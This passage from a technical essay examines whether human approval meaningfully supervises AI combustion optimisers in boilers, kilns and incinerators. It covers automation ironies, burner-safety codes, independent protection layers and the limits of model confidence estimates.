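A simulator that is consistently wrong will pass the scatter test. Both filters work during training, and Zhan and colleagues describe no similar check on the live recommendations. If the plant moves into unfamiliar conditions, the screen still shows recommended values as usual. Each appears under the control's current value, in red if the gap is large and yellow if it is moderate.

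In the trials, operators adjusted the boiler by following these recommendations:

| Station | Load | Length of test | Largest rise in efficiency, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanning | 270 MW | 60–90 minutes | 0.52 |
| Nanning | 290 MW | 60–90 minutes | 0.31 |
| Nanning | 310 MW | 60–90 minutes | 0.48 |
| Langfang | 200 MW | 79 minutes | 0.65 |
| Langfang | 250 MW | 63 minutes | 0.56 |
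| Langfang | 300 MW | 125 minutes | 0.51 |

The best result was at Langfang on 18 July 2020, when efficiency rose from 93.34% to 93.99% in about 60 minutes, so the same heat took about 0.7% less fuel. The exhaust gas cooled from 136.7°C to 128.1°C, and nitrogen oxides fell from about 128 to 119 mg per cubic metre.

The gain is probably real, because all six tests showed an improvement along with either cooler exhaust gas or less unburnt carbon. Its size is less certain, because each figure is the highest value reached and each test compared the boiler with its own starting point, without the repeated switching on and off that made the Suginami incinerator trial convincing. A crew that spends an hour tuning the fire while researchers watch might improve it a little without a model. The trials also can't show how operators treat the advice on an ordinary night shift, and Zhan and colleagues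 don't report how many recommendations operators rejected.

The oxygen in the flue gas fell in all three tests at Nanning, which Zhan and colleagues count as a sign of better combustion. They may well be right, since unburnt carbon also fell. But the margin of excess air shrank too, so the operator who approved the changes needed to know how carbon monoxide levels were changing.

### From advice to direct control

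*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) still lists DeepThermal as a real-world deployment. DeepThermal's lead researcher has since moved on to direct control in a less dangerous setting. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) let a model set the fans and water valves that cool two server rooms in a commercial data centre. The data centre's operator first allowed it to control 4 of the 11 cooling units in a room, then 6, then all of them. Over 2,000 hours in 2024, cooling efficiency improved by 14% to 21% and no temperature exceeded its safety limit. *Controlling Partially Observed Industrial System Based on Offline* (2025) reports that offline reinforcement learning, used to control a tank that thickens waste slurry at a copper mine, held the slurry's concentration over 12%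 closer to target than the alternatives. Neither success transfers easily to a boiler, where a mistake with fuel and air can cause an explosion.

Boilers also moved from advisory to closed-loop control in the 1990s. British and American power companies, with government support, developed GNOCIS, a neural-network optimiser, to cut nitrogen oxides and improve efficiency. *GNOCIS an update of the generic NOx control intelligent system*, from 1995, describes both an advisory and a closed-loop mode. *GNOCIS a Tool for Continuous Combustion Optimization of Utility Boilers* gives a detailed account of one of the first plants to use the software, Gaston Unit 4, a 270 MW coal-fired unit in Alabama. Gaston's engineers set out to build an advisory system and had no immediate plans to go further. During the project they decided that closed-loop operation would perform better and be easier to use, so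 they converted the system. In early closed-loop results, with the oxygen setting left out of the optimisation, boiler efficiency improved by nearly 0.4 percentage points.

Because the original plan was for an operator to look at every recommendation, the engineers saw less need for strict automatic checks on what the model recommended. They had to add safeguards before they could close the loop. A plant that drifts into direct control without a similar project could end up with neither the safeguards nor the operator's approval. The upgrade at Gaston also made it easier for operators to carry out recommendations while the system was still only advising. This makes advising more like direct control, because an operator who can accept a whole set of changes at once has less reason to think about each one.

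Later suppliers have sold both modes from the start. GNOCIS Plus, a successor whose network retrains itself as the plant changes, can be fully automatic or advisory, according to Modern Power Systems. Siemens also offers both modes in its system for cement kilns. The system uses 75 minutes of plant data to predict temperatures, oxygen and nitrogen oxides 15 and 30 minutes ahead, and recommends settings for kiln speed, fuel rate, fan speed and feed. It then checks the result against upper and lower limits and more than 200 rules drawn from operators' experience. The advisory version gives the recommendation to the operator, while the closed-loop version carries it out and displays a notice.

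Balakrishnan and colleagues report that heat use at one large kiln fell from 845 to 822 kcal per kilogram of clinker (the kiln's product), or about 2.7%. They compare one 24-hour period with another and don't say whether operators or the software adjusted the kiln, so the figure can't help an owner choose between software that advises and software that acts. They recommend starting with a period in which the software only advises and operators check the model's output for inconsistencies.

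In 2017, Mitsubishi Hitachi Power Systems began testing a model that proposed boiler settings at an 800 MW coal-fired unit in Taiwan. POWER's *Tests Incorporating AI in Coal Plant Boiler Combustion Tuning Reap Big Results* describes the model as a core part of a product that would eventually allow AI-controlled operation. There is a commercial reason to move from advice to control, because the longer the advice is good, the more the operator's approval looks like a delay. If operators accept 98% of recommendations, a manager will ask why the plant pays for the approval step. But a high acceptance rate, like a low count of manual interventions, can also mean that operators have stopped checking.

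### Whether approval is a real check

Approval works as a safeguard only if operators would refuse a bad recommendation. They are likely to check carefully in the first weeks, but after several hundred good recommendations, many will accept the next one out of habit. Control-room experiments with AI recommendations can show how often this happens. Advocates can reply that habit is a problem in closed-loop mode too, and that an operator who approves changes out of habit at least knows that a change has happened. That's true, and it should make a later fault easier to trace, but it won't prevent the bad change.

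A wrong recommendation can also do harm even if nobody follows it. If a furnace is slowly running short of air and the DeepThermal screen shows no red or yellow, an operator who was beginning to worry may decide that nothing is wrong. The operator then does nothing, and the log shows no rejected advice and no wrong action.

The amount of advice also matters. Hitachi Zosen's two incinerator models reassess the fire every minute and every 30 seconds. If each assessment produced a change for approval, the operator would face 180 decisions an hour, one every 20 seconds, possibly while looking after another furnace. That is too many for anyone to examine. Advocates would answer that an adviser should report only changes worth making, which is the purpose of DeepThermal's colours. This can probably work for a coal-fired boiler at steady load, but probably not for a waste fire that needs frequent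 small corrections, which is why the incinerator builders adopted closed-loop control.

Delay follows the same pattern. As a rough guide:

share of the benefit lost = time taken to approve / time the condition lasts

If a change in coal quality lasts four hours and the operator takes ten minutes to respond, the plant loses about 4% of the benefit. If a wet load of waste disturbs the fire for 20 minutes, the same delay loses half of it, and the correction may arrive when the fire is already recovering and push it too far the other way. DeepThermal's gains built up over about an hour, so operators could have considered each move for a few minutes and lost little of the benefit. The Siemens forecasts of 15 and 30 minutes also leave time to think. For slow optimisation, the claim that waiting for approval loses the benefit is therefore weak.

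The hardest objection to answer is that when a recommendation involves many controls at once, an operator can turn sound advice into a bad move by approving only part of it. A recommendation from DeepThermal can cover 30 or more settings that make sense only together. Suppose the burners of a furnace get on average 1.15 times the air they need, but one gets only 1.02 times. The model recommends sending more air to that burner and cutting total air by 5%. An operator who distrusts the unfamiliar damper positions, but is used to trimming total air, might accept only the cut. The weak burner would then get 1.02 × 0.95 = 0.97 times the air it needs. Cross-limiting would not prevent this, because total air would still be 9% above the requirement.

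An operator who can't work out what a combined move will do can only judge it by whether the model has been right before, which adds no independent check. Operators' checks are also weaker when they rely on the same instruments as the model. If one recommendation in 100 is bad and operators reject nine out of ten bad ones, one bad recommendation gets through for every 1,000 made. But if the bad ones all come from an oxygen analyser that reads too high, nearly all of them get through, because the operator sees the same false reading and the recommended cut in air looks sensible.

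Advocates reasonably answer that the operator doesn't need to prove that 30 settings are the best possible. The operator needs to know that the move stays within familiar limits, make it in steps, watch carbon monoxide and the flames after each step, and reverse it if either gets worse. Operators can do this, provided that the carbon monoxide reading and the view of the flames don't depend on the faulty analyser. It takes time and attention, so a plant that adopts advisory mode as a safeguard can't also count on it to free the operator for other work.

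Balakrishnan and colleagues complain that most kiln operators set the fuel rate at a level they find comfortable, which keeps fuel use high. An advisory system is partly meant to move operators away from those settings. If they can refuse any advice that makes them uncomfortable, much of the fuel saving disappears, but if managers press them to accept it, the plant loses much of the protection that their judgment provides. Some of the operators' caution wastes fuel and some is a margin against faults they have seen before, and the model's efficiency score can't distinguish between the two.

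The Baldwin power station in Illinois used an arrangement between approving every move and approving none. James, McDermott and colleagues (2008), in *Demonstration of Integrated Optimization Software at the Baldwin Energy Complex*, describe an optimiser that adjusted fuel and air directly, while operators could switch individual adjustments or the whole system on or off. Nitrogen oxides fell by 12% to 14%, against a target of 5%. An experienced operator can judge whether a model should move a particular damper today, with one mill out of service and a burner not working properly, far more reliably than whether 30 new settings are right. But once the operator has switched an adjustment on, the optimiser makes those moves without approval, so somebody still has to notice a bad one.

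## The view that safety should not depend on the supervisor

Closed-loop control and advisory mode both need an operator who notices when the model is wrong. Human-factors researchers have long doubted that the operator of a highly automated plant can do this reliably. Safety engineers doubt it because some furnace faults become dangerous faster than anyone can respond. Both groups would rather build the plant so that a bad control action by the model doesn't cause an explosion even if the operator misses it.

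### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who wrote mainly about process plants, made the human-factors case in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate. On a running plant, operators are left to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

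People are bad at watching a display where very little happens. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep an effective watch on one for more than about half an hour. The plant therefore needs an alarm to detect problems, and somebody then has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators log the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

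Even an attentive operator may be unable to check an automatic system's decisions. The plant uses the system because it decides faster than a person or takes more into account, so the operator can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable. Human judgement that wasn't good enough to make the decision may not be good enough to check it. DeepThermal, the coal-boiler adviser, is a good example because it can recommend 30 or more settings at once.

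Taking over is harder still. Experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while beginners overshoot and make it oscillate. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may control the plant like a beginner when taking over. The operator will then find it hard to tell whether the original fault or the last correction is causing the oscillation.

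Operators' knowledge of the process also fades. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching can't replace that experience. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would lack. Incinerator builders who train models on veterans' corrections similarly rely on skills that later operators may not have.

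An operator also needs an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators may come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over must act without that feel.

Finally, operators take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but automation tends to leave them less skilled and busier. Bainbridge concludes that it leaves the operator a task "only possible for someone who is in on-line control."

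Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose an airflow sensor's reading drifts upward by 1% a week, so the furnace gets less air than the screen shows. An oxygen trim loop that can add up to 10% more air will hold the flue gas at 3% oxygen for about ten weeks. An operator watching the oxygen trend sees nothing wrong until the trim reaches its limit and the oxygen starts to fall.

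The argument also applies to advisory mode. According to Bainbridge, operators who follow advice react more slowly than those who work out the sequence of actions themselves, and they get no practice in thinking. If they only carry out instructions, a machine could do that more reliably.

Bainbridge's premises are claims about people, so later experiments on complacency and takeover can test them. They apply most strongly where the operator has least to do, because frequent alarms, as she points out, give operators plenty of practice. The Mito incinerator's crew still corrected the fire several times a day with AI in use, so they should stay in better practice than the Suginami crew, who at one stage hardly intervened at all. A better model therefore leaves its supervisor less practised, and Bainbridge suggests that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in operator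 training.

She still saw a role for operators. If shutdown is simple and cheap, she would automate it, but manual shutdown can work if the process can wait several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. If a failure takes only a few seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she thinks nobody should build the plant.

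### How long a furnace allows

Losing the flame is one of the fast failures. Consider a 10 MW burner on natural gas that gives 36 MJ per cubic metre:

gas flow = 10 MJ/s ÷ 36 MJ/m³ = 0.28 m³/s

If the flame goes out and the fuel valve stays open, all of this gas enters the furnace unburnt. Methane can burn once it makes up 5% of its mixture with air. In a furnace of 100 cubic metres, that means 5 cubic metres of gas:

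time = 5 m³ ÷ 0.28 m³/s ≈ 18 s

Those 5 cubic metres hold 180 MJ. The burner would normally release that much heat over the same 18 seconds, but an explosion releases it in a fraction of a second.

The calculation assumes that the gas spreads evenly through a closed box of fresh air, but in a real furnace the fan keeps blowing and pushes some of the gas out through the stack. With 15% excess air, the mixture leaving the burner is about 8% gas. If it mixes evenly with what is already in the furnace, the average concentration there takes about 27 seconds to reach 5%. Flue gas left over from the fire also contains too little oxygen to support much burning, so a flammable mixture takes even longer to form.

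Other simplifications make the 18-second estimate too long. Gas that warms to 800°C expands to nearly four times its volume, so it could fill 5% of the furnace in about 5 seconds. The mixture near the burner is also flammable from the start, so hot brickwork could ignite a pocket of it long before the average concentration reaches 5%. The time available is probably between a few seconds and half a minute.

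Suppose an alarm sounds the moment the flame goes out. The operator takes 5 seconds to find the right screen, 10 seconds to decide that the flame is really out and the detector isn't faulty, and 3 seconds to reach the trip button. The 18 seconds are used up before the valve begins to close, even if the operator was at the desk with nothing else to deal with.

Refinery engineers don't count on a person here either. In a discussion published by AFPM, the US refiners' trade association, Tariq Malik of CITGO said he had thought a four-second delay before a furnace trip gave the board operator a chance to react. But he added that the delay was so short, "You might as well not have a time delay." An engineer from Andeavor, another refiner, replied that the four seconds were probably there to let a blip in the instruments settle.

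An automatic system can act in time. *Burner flame failure controls*, in New York State's rulebook (N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs.), requires burners of 400,000 Btu an hour (117 kW) or more to cut power to the main fuel valve within 4 seconds of flame failure, and the valve to close within the next 5 seconds. In the example furnace, 9 seconds at full flow would admit 2.5 cubic metres of gas, half the amount needed to make the average mixture flammable.

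These times are the same in closed-loop and advisory mode. The model can affect how often the flame goes out, but once the flame is out, neither the model nor its supervisor can be the main protection. With a slower fault, such as a closed valve that leaks 1% of the full gas flow into the same furnace, 5 cubic metres would take 30 minutes to enter. That is long enough for an operator to act if something shows that the valve is leaking.

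### What the burner codes require

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) publishes the US codes for burners. NFPA 85 covers boilers, and NFPA 86 covers ovens and other furnaces. Under both codes, machinery responds to flame loss, and people have tasks to do before lighting the burner and after a trip.

NFPA (2018) requires at least eight complete air changes to purge a watertube boiler, where the fire surrounds tubes of water, before ignition. A firetube boiler, where hot gas runs inside the tubes, needs at least four. These requirements come from a revision of NFPA's rules for single-burner boilers. If the fresh air mixes evenly with the gas in the furnace, each change leaves about 37% of the old gas. A furnace initially full of methane would hold 1.8% after four changes and 0.03% after eight, both safely below 5%. Eight changes would take roughly four to six minutes in the 100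 cubic metre furnace.

Next, the igniter must show a flame within 10 seconds, or all fuel shuts off. Many systems allow only 4 seconds. The main burner then has up to 10 seconds to light on gas or light oil, and up to 15 on heavy oil. Burners light at a low firing rate, so a failed attempt lets in little fuel. At one-fifth of full fire, 10 seconds would put about 0.56 cubic metres of fuel into the example furnace, a ninth of the dangerous amount.

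If the flame fails later, the system cuts fuel to the burner and the igniter and blows air through the furnace for at least another 15 seconds. NFPA lets some boilers relight on their own after an ordinary stop, such as one for high steam pressure, but a trained operator must reset a boiler that has lost its flame before it can relight.

Under the same text, manual burner management systems for single-burner boilers "shall not be installed for new installations or major alterations." Older boilers may still have a "manual supervised" system, in which a trained operator carries out the start-up steps, but interlocks must confirm each step and block it until conditions are right. NFPA had therefore decided that a trained person following the correct procedure is not enough protection for a new boiler of this kind.

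*Why AC800M High Integrity is used in Burner Management System Applications*, a paper by Duran for the control-system maker ABB, reprints the rules in NFPA 85's 2011 edition that keep burner management separate from combustion control. Apart from an exception for single-burner boilers, the separation extends to the processor, inputs, outputs and power supply. No single failure in the burner management system may prevent a necessary fuel trip, and if the logic fails, the fuel must shut off. The operator's trip button must bypass the logic and operate the trip relay directly. Nobody may change the logic while the boiler is running, which would exclude a model that retrains itself on new data, as some of the optimisers for incinerators and boilers do.

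NFPA 86 also requires safety sensors and shut-off devices to be independent of those used for normal operation. Intertek's *Standards Update Notice* (2019) lists this rule among the changes in that year's edition. Another new rule forbids using an air pressure switch to prove airflow if someone could close a valve downstream of it. With the valve closed, the switch would still register adequate pressure while hardly any air reached the fire. This hazard matters more in a plant where optimisation software adjusts the dampers all day.

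NFPA has since updated both codes. The latest edition of NFPA 85, the *Boiler and Combustion Systems Hazards Code* (2022), is the 2023 edition, and its contents list still shows separate sections for burner management logic, flame monitoring and combustion control. HFM Magazine's *NFPA weekly update* announced committee meetings in March 2026 on the next edition. NFPA published a new edition of NFPA 86, the *Standard for Ovens and Furnaces* (2026), in May 2026.

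Recent editions of NFPA 86 have allowed more sharing of hardware. Emerson reports that the standard no longer requires a separate device for the high-temperature cut-off, and that the emergency button can connect to a suitably certified safety controller instead of a hardwired trip circuit. The button must still be physical, not on a screen.

### Why independence matters

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants, has a more general requirement for independence. *Integrated Safety for a Single BMS* (Jenkins and Goble, 2016) explains that where control and safety share equipment, engineers must show that no single failure of that equipment can both cause the hazard and disable the protection against it. The simplest way to meet this requirement is to use entirely separate equipment for control and safety.

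Jenkins and Goble give another reason to keep control and safety logic in separate machines. Many plants let engineers change control settings, and even the control strategy, without much formal approval, but require changes to safety logic to be justified and approved first. Separate machines make it harder for a casual change to reach the safety logic. This difference in approval practice is likely to be greater with a learned model, because suppliers advertise frequent retraining as a benefit.

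Jenkins and Goble also argue against too much separation. Two sets of equipment with different programming languages and maintenance procedures can confuse maintenance staff, whose mistakes reduce safety. For a small boiler with one burner, a single certified controller with the safety logic isolated inside it may therefore be safer. NFPA 85 has allowed this since 2015. Their company, exida, wrote the paper for Siemens, which sells such a controller, but the point about maintenance is plausible. In their example analysis, they still note that control and safety may need separate measurements of airflow, water level and steam pressure. The case for separation is strongest for sensors, because a wrong reading can cause errors in every system that uses it.

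Layer-of-protection analysis puts numbers on this. Engineers estimate how often a dangerous situation arises (a demand) and multiply by the chance that each layer of protection fails. Suppose that a furnace starts to run short of air once in ten years, that the operator fails to correct it 1 time in 10, and that the safety system fails to trip 1 time in 100:

accidents per year = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001

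That is one accident in 10,000 years for one furnace, or one in ten years somewhere among a thousand similar furnaces.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. If the shortage begins with an airflow sensor that reads too high, the sensor misleads both the model and the operator, and the chance that the operator fails rises from 1 in 10 to nearly 1.

| Where the false reading goes | Operator fails | Safety system fails | Accidents per year |
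|---|---|---|---|
| nowhere: all layers independent | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| to the operator, in half of all demands | 0.55 on average | 0.01 | 0.00055 |
| to the operator, in every demand | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| to the operator and the safety system, in every demand | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

When the operator relies on the faulty sensor every time, accidents become ten times as frequent. If the safety system relies on it too, every demand leads to an accident, so there is one every ten years, even though the drawings still show three separate layers. Giving the operator a second reading, such as carbon monoxide from a different analyser, would restore some of the lost protection.

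Jenkins and Goble add that engineers must not count a protection layer inside the control system when a failure of that system starts the accident. If a model and the alarm that should warn the operator both run in the control system, engineers should not count an operator who depends on that alarm as a protection layer. This is the strictest form of the safety engineers' view, and under it many plants that describe their AI as supervised would probably have to leave the supervisor out of the calculation.

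The same multiplication can test the incinerator builders' claim that better control makes a plant safer. If a model halves the number of demands to 0.05 a year and nothing else changes, accidents also halve. But if the operator becomes so used to good control that the chance of missing a fault rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the accident rate is 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.0002 a year, twice the original figure. The safety system's factor of 0.01 is the same in both cases, so more attentive supervision could still make a real difference.

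Leaving the operator out can mean that the automatic protection has to be more reliable. Chemical Engineering's *The Illusion of Safety* (2026), a notice for a webinar, gives one accident in 100,000 years as an example of a strict company target. With 0.1 demands a year and no credit for the operator, the automatic protection could fail only once in 10,000 demands. This is the strictest end of safety integrity level (SIL) 3, which covers systems that fail between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 demands. According to the notice, burner management built to the NFPA codes typically performs at about SIL 2, between once in 100 and once in 1,000. A plant could close the gap by adding another independent layer of protection or by reducing the number of demands, which a good combustion model might help it do. The notice is advertising, but it's right that following a code doesn't guarantee a particular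 level of risk.

### What automatic protection leaves to people

Automatic protection acts only on conditions that an engineer thought of and gave it a way to detect. Soot blowing, for example, uses jets of steam or air to clean soot from boiler tubes. NFPA warns that doing this at a poor fuel-air ratio has led to explosive clouds of soot and air. The interlocks it requires stop automatic soot blowing when the burner is off or starting up, but they don't stop a model from cutting the air too far while the soot blowers are working. Someone has to program a limit on air reduction into the model or notice the conflict at the time.

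Safety engineers can answer that another interlock will close a known gap. The usual trips can miss a slow shortage of air, for example, but Unified Facilities Criteria (2001), a US military design guide, lists an optional interlock that shuts off fuel when the flue gas contains too much combustible gas. An owner who puts a learned model in charge of excess air has a good reason to install one. Adding interlocks still doesn't help with hazards nobody has foreseen. Bainbridge points out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault for training either, but people can learn general problem-solving strategies.

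More trips also bring risks. A sudden loss of fire can damage a boiler, and every unnecessary trip leads to another start-up. Crews may also lose patience with a system that often trips for no reason and try to bypass it. The safety system at Martinez in California had been bypassed, so it gave no protection.

Engineers can reduce false trips without making real ones less likely to work. The rules that Duran reprints allow a trip on the middle reading of three sensors, so that one faulty sensor can neither cause a trip nor prevent one. Suppose each sensor gives a false alarm once in ten years and takes a day to repair. A single sensor would cause a false trip every ten years. With three, any of them could fail first, but one of the other two would have to fail within the same day:

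false trips per year = (3 × 0.1) × (2 × 0.1) × 1/365 = 0.00016

That comes to about one false trip in 6,000 years. A real furnace would have them more often, because dirt or ice can affect all three sensors at once, but false trips are still a weak reason to rely on an operator to handle flame loss.

The figure of 1 failure in 100 for the safety system still depends on technicians who test it and managers who will stop the furnace for the test, even if it doesn't depend on the supervisor. A trip valve can jam without anyone knowing until the next test or emergency. If that happens on average once in 50 years and technicians test the valve every year, the chance that it is jammed in an emergency is about 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.01. With a test every five years, it is about 0.05. Heat Treat Today's *Understanding 2 Recent NFPA 86 Updates for Metal Processors* explains that the standard now requires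 a yearly check that each part of the fuel safety equipment is present and working. The operating and maintenance rules apply to old furnaces as well as new ones. In comments published by NFPA (2021), the engineer John Puskar said that in his experience most owners don't understand this.

Cutting off the fuel works best for gas and oil. In an incinerator, a trip can shut off the auxiliary burners and stop the waste feed, but the waste already on the grate keeps burning and still needs air. Engineers can automate much of the response, including keeping the fans running and the feed closed, but the furnace remains hot and full of fuel for some time, and someone may have to judge how the fire is dying down. Many published examples of closed-loop AI control come from incinerators, where the case for relying on an automatic trip is weaker than for a gas boiler.

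Trips are also poorly suited to catching slow damage. A tube that runs slightly too hot for months may never reach a limit, and neither may a fire that produces somewhat too much carbon monoxide. Tighter limits would catch more of these problems but would also shut down furnaces that only needed a small adjustment. An operator or engineer can do better by comparing the trends with an inspection of the equipment, and usually has hours or days to do so. The argument from time therefore doesn't apply to these hazards, though Bainbridge's argument about attention and skill still does.

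The argument also applies to start-up. NFPA requires a trained operator to be present when an automatic single-burner boiler starts from cold or restarts after a trip. If good automation reduces restarts to two a year and five crews share the shifts, each crew will perform one about every two and a half years.

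## Whether a confident prediction is a safe one

An owner could let the model make moves by itself when its stated confidence is high, and have it call the board operator when its stated confidence is low. If that worked, it would answer much of Bainbridge's objection, since nobody would have to watch a screen for a rare mistake. It would also answer the main complaint about advisory mode, because the operator would stop spending time on moves that were obviously fine.

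A confident, accurate prediction can still lead to an unsafe action. Suppose a model forecasts with 97% confidence that steam flow will sag within ten minutes, and raises the fuel by 3%. The 97% is the model's estimate of its accuracy, meaning how often forecasts like this come true. Safety depends on what 3% more fuel does to this furnace now. If the furnace is short of air, the steam may well sag as forecast, which would justify the model's confidence, but the extra fuel is still dangerous. A mistaken forecast that led the model to add a little air to a healthy fire would waste some fuel but would not be dangerous.

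### What a confidence figure promises

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right:

P(prediction is right | stated confidence = *p*) = *p*

Of 1,000 forecasts made with 90% confidence, about 900 should come true. For a quantity such as temperature, the model can give a range, and a 95% range should contain the true value 95% of the time. Coverage is the share of these ranges that actually contain the true value.

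Calibration is measured on average, so even a useless model can be well calibrated. If a furnace is short of air for one minute in 1,000, a model that always outputs "enough air, 99.9% confident" is perfectly calibrated but never gives a warning.

Some recent forecasting models are well calibrated in ordinary use. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested large networks already trained on many kinds of time series and found no systematic over- or underconfidence in their short-term forecasts. It did not settle whether the models stay well calibrated when conditions change. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that correcting a neural network's confidence after training helped in familiar conditions, but helped less as conditions moved away from the training data, and in extreme cases made the confidence figures worse.

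### Ensembles, conformal prediction and novelty detection

An ensemble is a group of models, often five networks that start from different random values and learn from the same data. Engineers treat disagreement among them as a sign that a prediction is uncertain. But agreement doesn't guarantee that a prediction is right, because the networks can all make the same mistake about a situation missing from their shared data. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) found that ensembles correctly gave wider ranges where their errors were larger, but the ranges were still too narrow.

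Conformal prediction puts a range around each forecast, with a guaranteed chance of containing the true value. Engineers hold back some past records, run the finished model on them and rank its errors by size. With 99 held-back records, they take the 95th smallest error and extend the range that far on either side of every new forecast. If that error is 12°C and the model forecasts 900°C, the range is 888–912°C. When a new record of the same kind is added to the ranking, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so the range has a 95% chance of containing the true value.

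The guarantee holds for any type of model, even a bad one, though a bad model gives wide ranges. It does require the new record to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) compares this condition to a stable process that is under control. The guarantee no longer applies when the process stops being stable, which is when a plant most needs a warning.

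Lawal and colleagues used seven engineering datasets to test 12 methods for putting a range around a prediction, first in familiar conditions and then in conditions that were rare or absent in the training data. For a power plant, for example, they trained on the coolest 75% of hours and tested on the hottest 25%. In familiar conditions, the conformal methods' ranges contained the true value in at least 94.6% of cases on every dataset, against a target of 95%. In unfamiliar conditions, average coverage for the 11 methods that always gave a range fell to between 40% and 75%. No method was reliably better than the others, and tuning a method on familiar data didn't predict whether it would improve on unfamiliar data.

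The twelfth method gives more weight to held-back records that resemble the current case, and gives no answer when too few of them do. It stayed close to 95% on the cases it answered, but it gave no answer on 85% of the unfamiliar ones. A plant could use a missing answer as a signal to call the operator, but at one decision a minute in unfamiliar conditions, that would mean 51 calls an hour.

Lawal and colleagues' most relevant case for furnaces is an air-quality sensor on an Italian street. They trained models on its readings up to the end of November and tested them on the following winter. On any single input, at most 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the earlier range, but cold weather and an ageing sensor had changed how the readings related to the true level of carbon monoxide. Reweighting the data cannot detect that kind of change.

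Some methods adapt by widening the predicted range after a miss and narrowing it after a run of hits. In simulations with a sudden change in average level, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) found that standard conformal prediction fell from its 90% target to about 84%, while several adaptive versions stayed near 90%. *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points* (2025) objects that such methods react only after the change, so coverage is poor for a period that may carry a lot of risk. A long-run average can hide that period, because two hours of wrong ranges lower a month's coverage by less than 0.3 percentage points. The adaptive methods also need the true value soon after each forecast. If an oxygen analyser drifts, the program compares its forecasts with false readings and may find nothing wrong.

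Novelty detection checks whether current readings resemble the training data. Often, a network learns to compress and rebuild normal readings, and a poor rebuild indicates that the readings are unfamiliar. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025) uses this method on a space rocket and sets the alarm threshold by conformal prediction. This limits false alarms on normal data to a chosen rate but does not guarantee how many real novelties the detector will catch. Even at a 1% rate, checking every minute produces about 14 false alarms a day. In *TS-OOD*, Gungor, Rios and colleagues (2025) tested existing detectors on several time-series datasets, and most performed poorly.

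These ranges are more useful for choosing a cautious adjustment than for deciding whether the operator or the AI should be in control. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (2026) uses them to build a safety margin into the process conditions it recommends. A furnace optimiser could do the same. If it forecasts 2.5% oxygen with a range of 1.7% to 3.3%, it can check the low end, 1.7%, against the plant's minimum.

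### Fourteen wrong moves a day, or 274

Suppose the model makes one decision a minute and acts alone whenever its confidence passes a threshold. If 95% of decisions pass and 99% of those are right:

decisions per day = 24 × 60 = 1,440

unflagged decisions = 0.95 × 1,440 = 1,368

unflagged wrong moves = 0.01 × 1,368 ≈ 14

The other 72 decisions go to the operator, one every 20 minutes. Suppose the plant then receives a new fuel, and the model's accuracy falls to 80% while its stated confidence stays the same. Unflagged wrong moves rise to 0.20 × 1,368 ≈ 274. The operator still gets 72 decisions, so the two days look the same from the control room.

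The number of errors is a poor measure of danger, however. Fourteen scattered errors probably include some cuts in air and some increases, and the next minute's decision may undo each one. The 274 errors have a common cause, so if the new fuel needs more air than the model allows for, nearly all of them push the furnace in the same direction. A single error can also matter more than all the others if it comes when the furnace has no safety margin left.

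The right threshold depends on what a mistake would cost. If a correct move gains *G* and a wrong one loses *L*, acting pays on average only when

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, or *p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*)

King reports in *Practical Process Control Part 18* that once a heater has too little air, the loss from unburnt fuel grows ten times as steeply as the saving from cutting air, or twenty times if the heater preheats its air. If the loss from a wrong move (*L*) is ten times the gain from a right one (*G*), the model needs 91% confidence. If it is twenty times, the model needs 95%. These thresholds account only for fuel costs. If a wrong move could cause an explosion costing a million times what a right one saves, the model would need 99.9999% confidence.

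Nobody can check a figure like that, because the same rule that limits what a short trial can prove would require about three million decisions without a serious error, or nearly six years at one decision a minute. Those decisions would also have to be made in conditions like the dangerous ones, which plants try hard to avoid.

### How a model becomes confidently wrong

A faulty sensor or an air leak can make a model's predictions wrong while its inputs still look normal. Many furnaces have their oxygen analyser in the stack, downstream of places where outside air can leak in. If the gas leaving the fire holds 1% oxygen, a leak equal to 11% of its volume makes the analyser read 3%, which looks healthy. In Control Global's *A practical understanding of furnace pressure control solutions*, the control engineer Vivek Dabholkar says he has seen stack oxygen as high as 6% because of bad leaks.

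In *Understanding control hazards in fired-heater operations*, refinery consultant Norman Lieberman reports that an operator in Port Arthur, Texas, accidentally turned on a third air blower, and the heater's outlet temperature jumped from 680°F to 720°F (360°C to 382°C) with no extra fuel. The heater had therefore been short of air, even though the oxygen reading in its stack was above the plant's 3% target. Lieberman adds that closing the burners' air inlets can raise this reading when leaks are large, because the stronger suction draws in more outside air. A model trained on data from such a heater could predict that cutting the air increases the oxygen.

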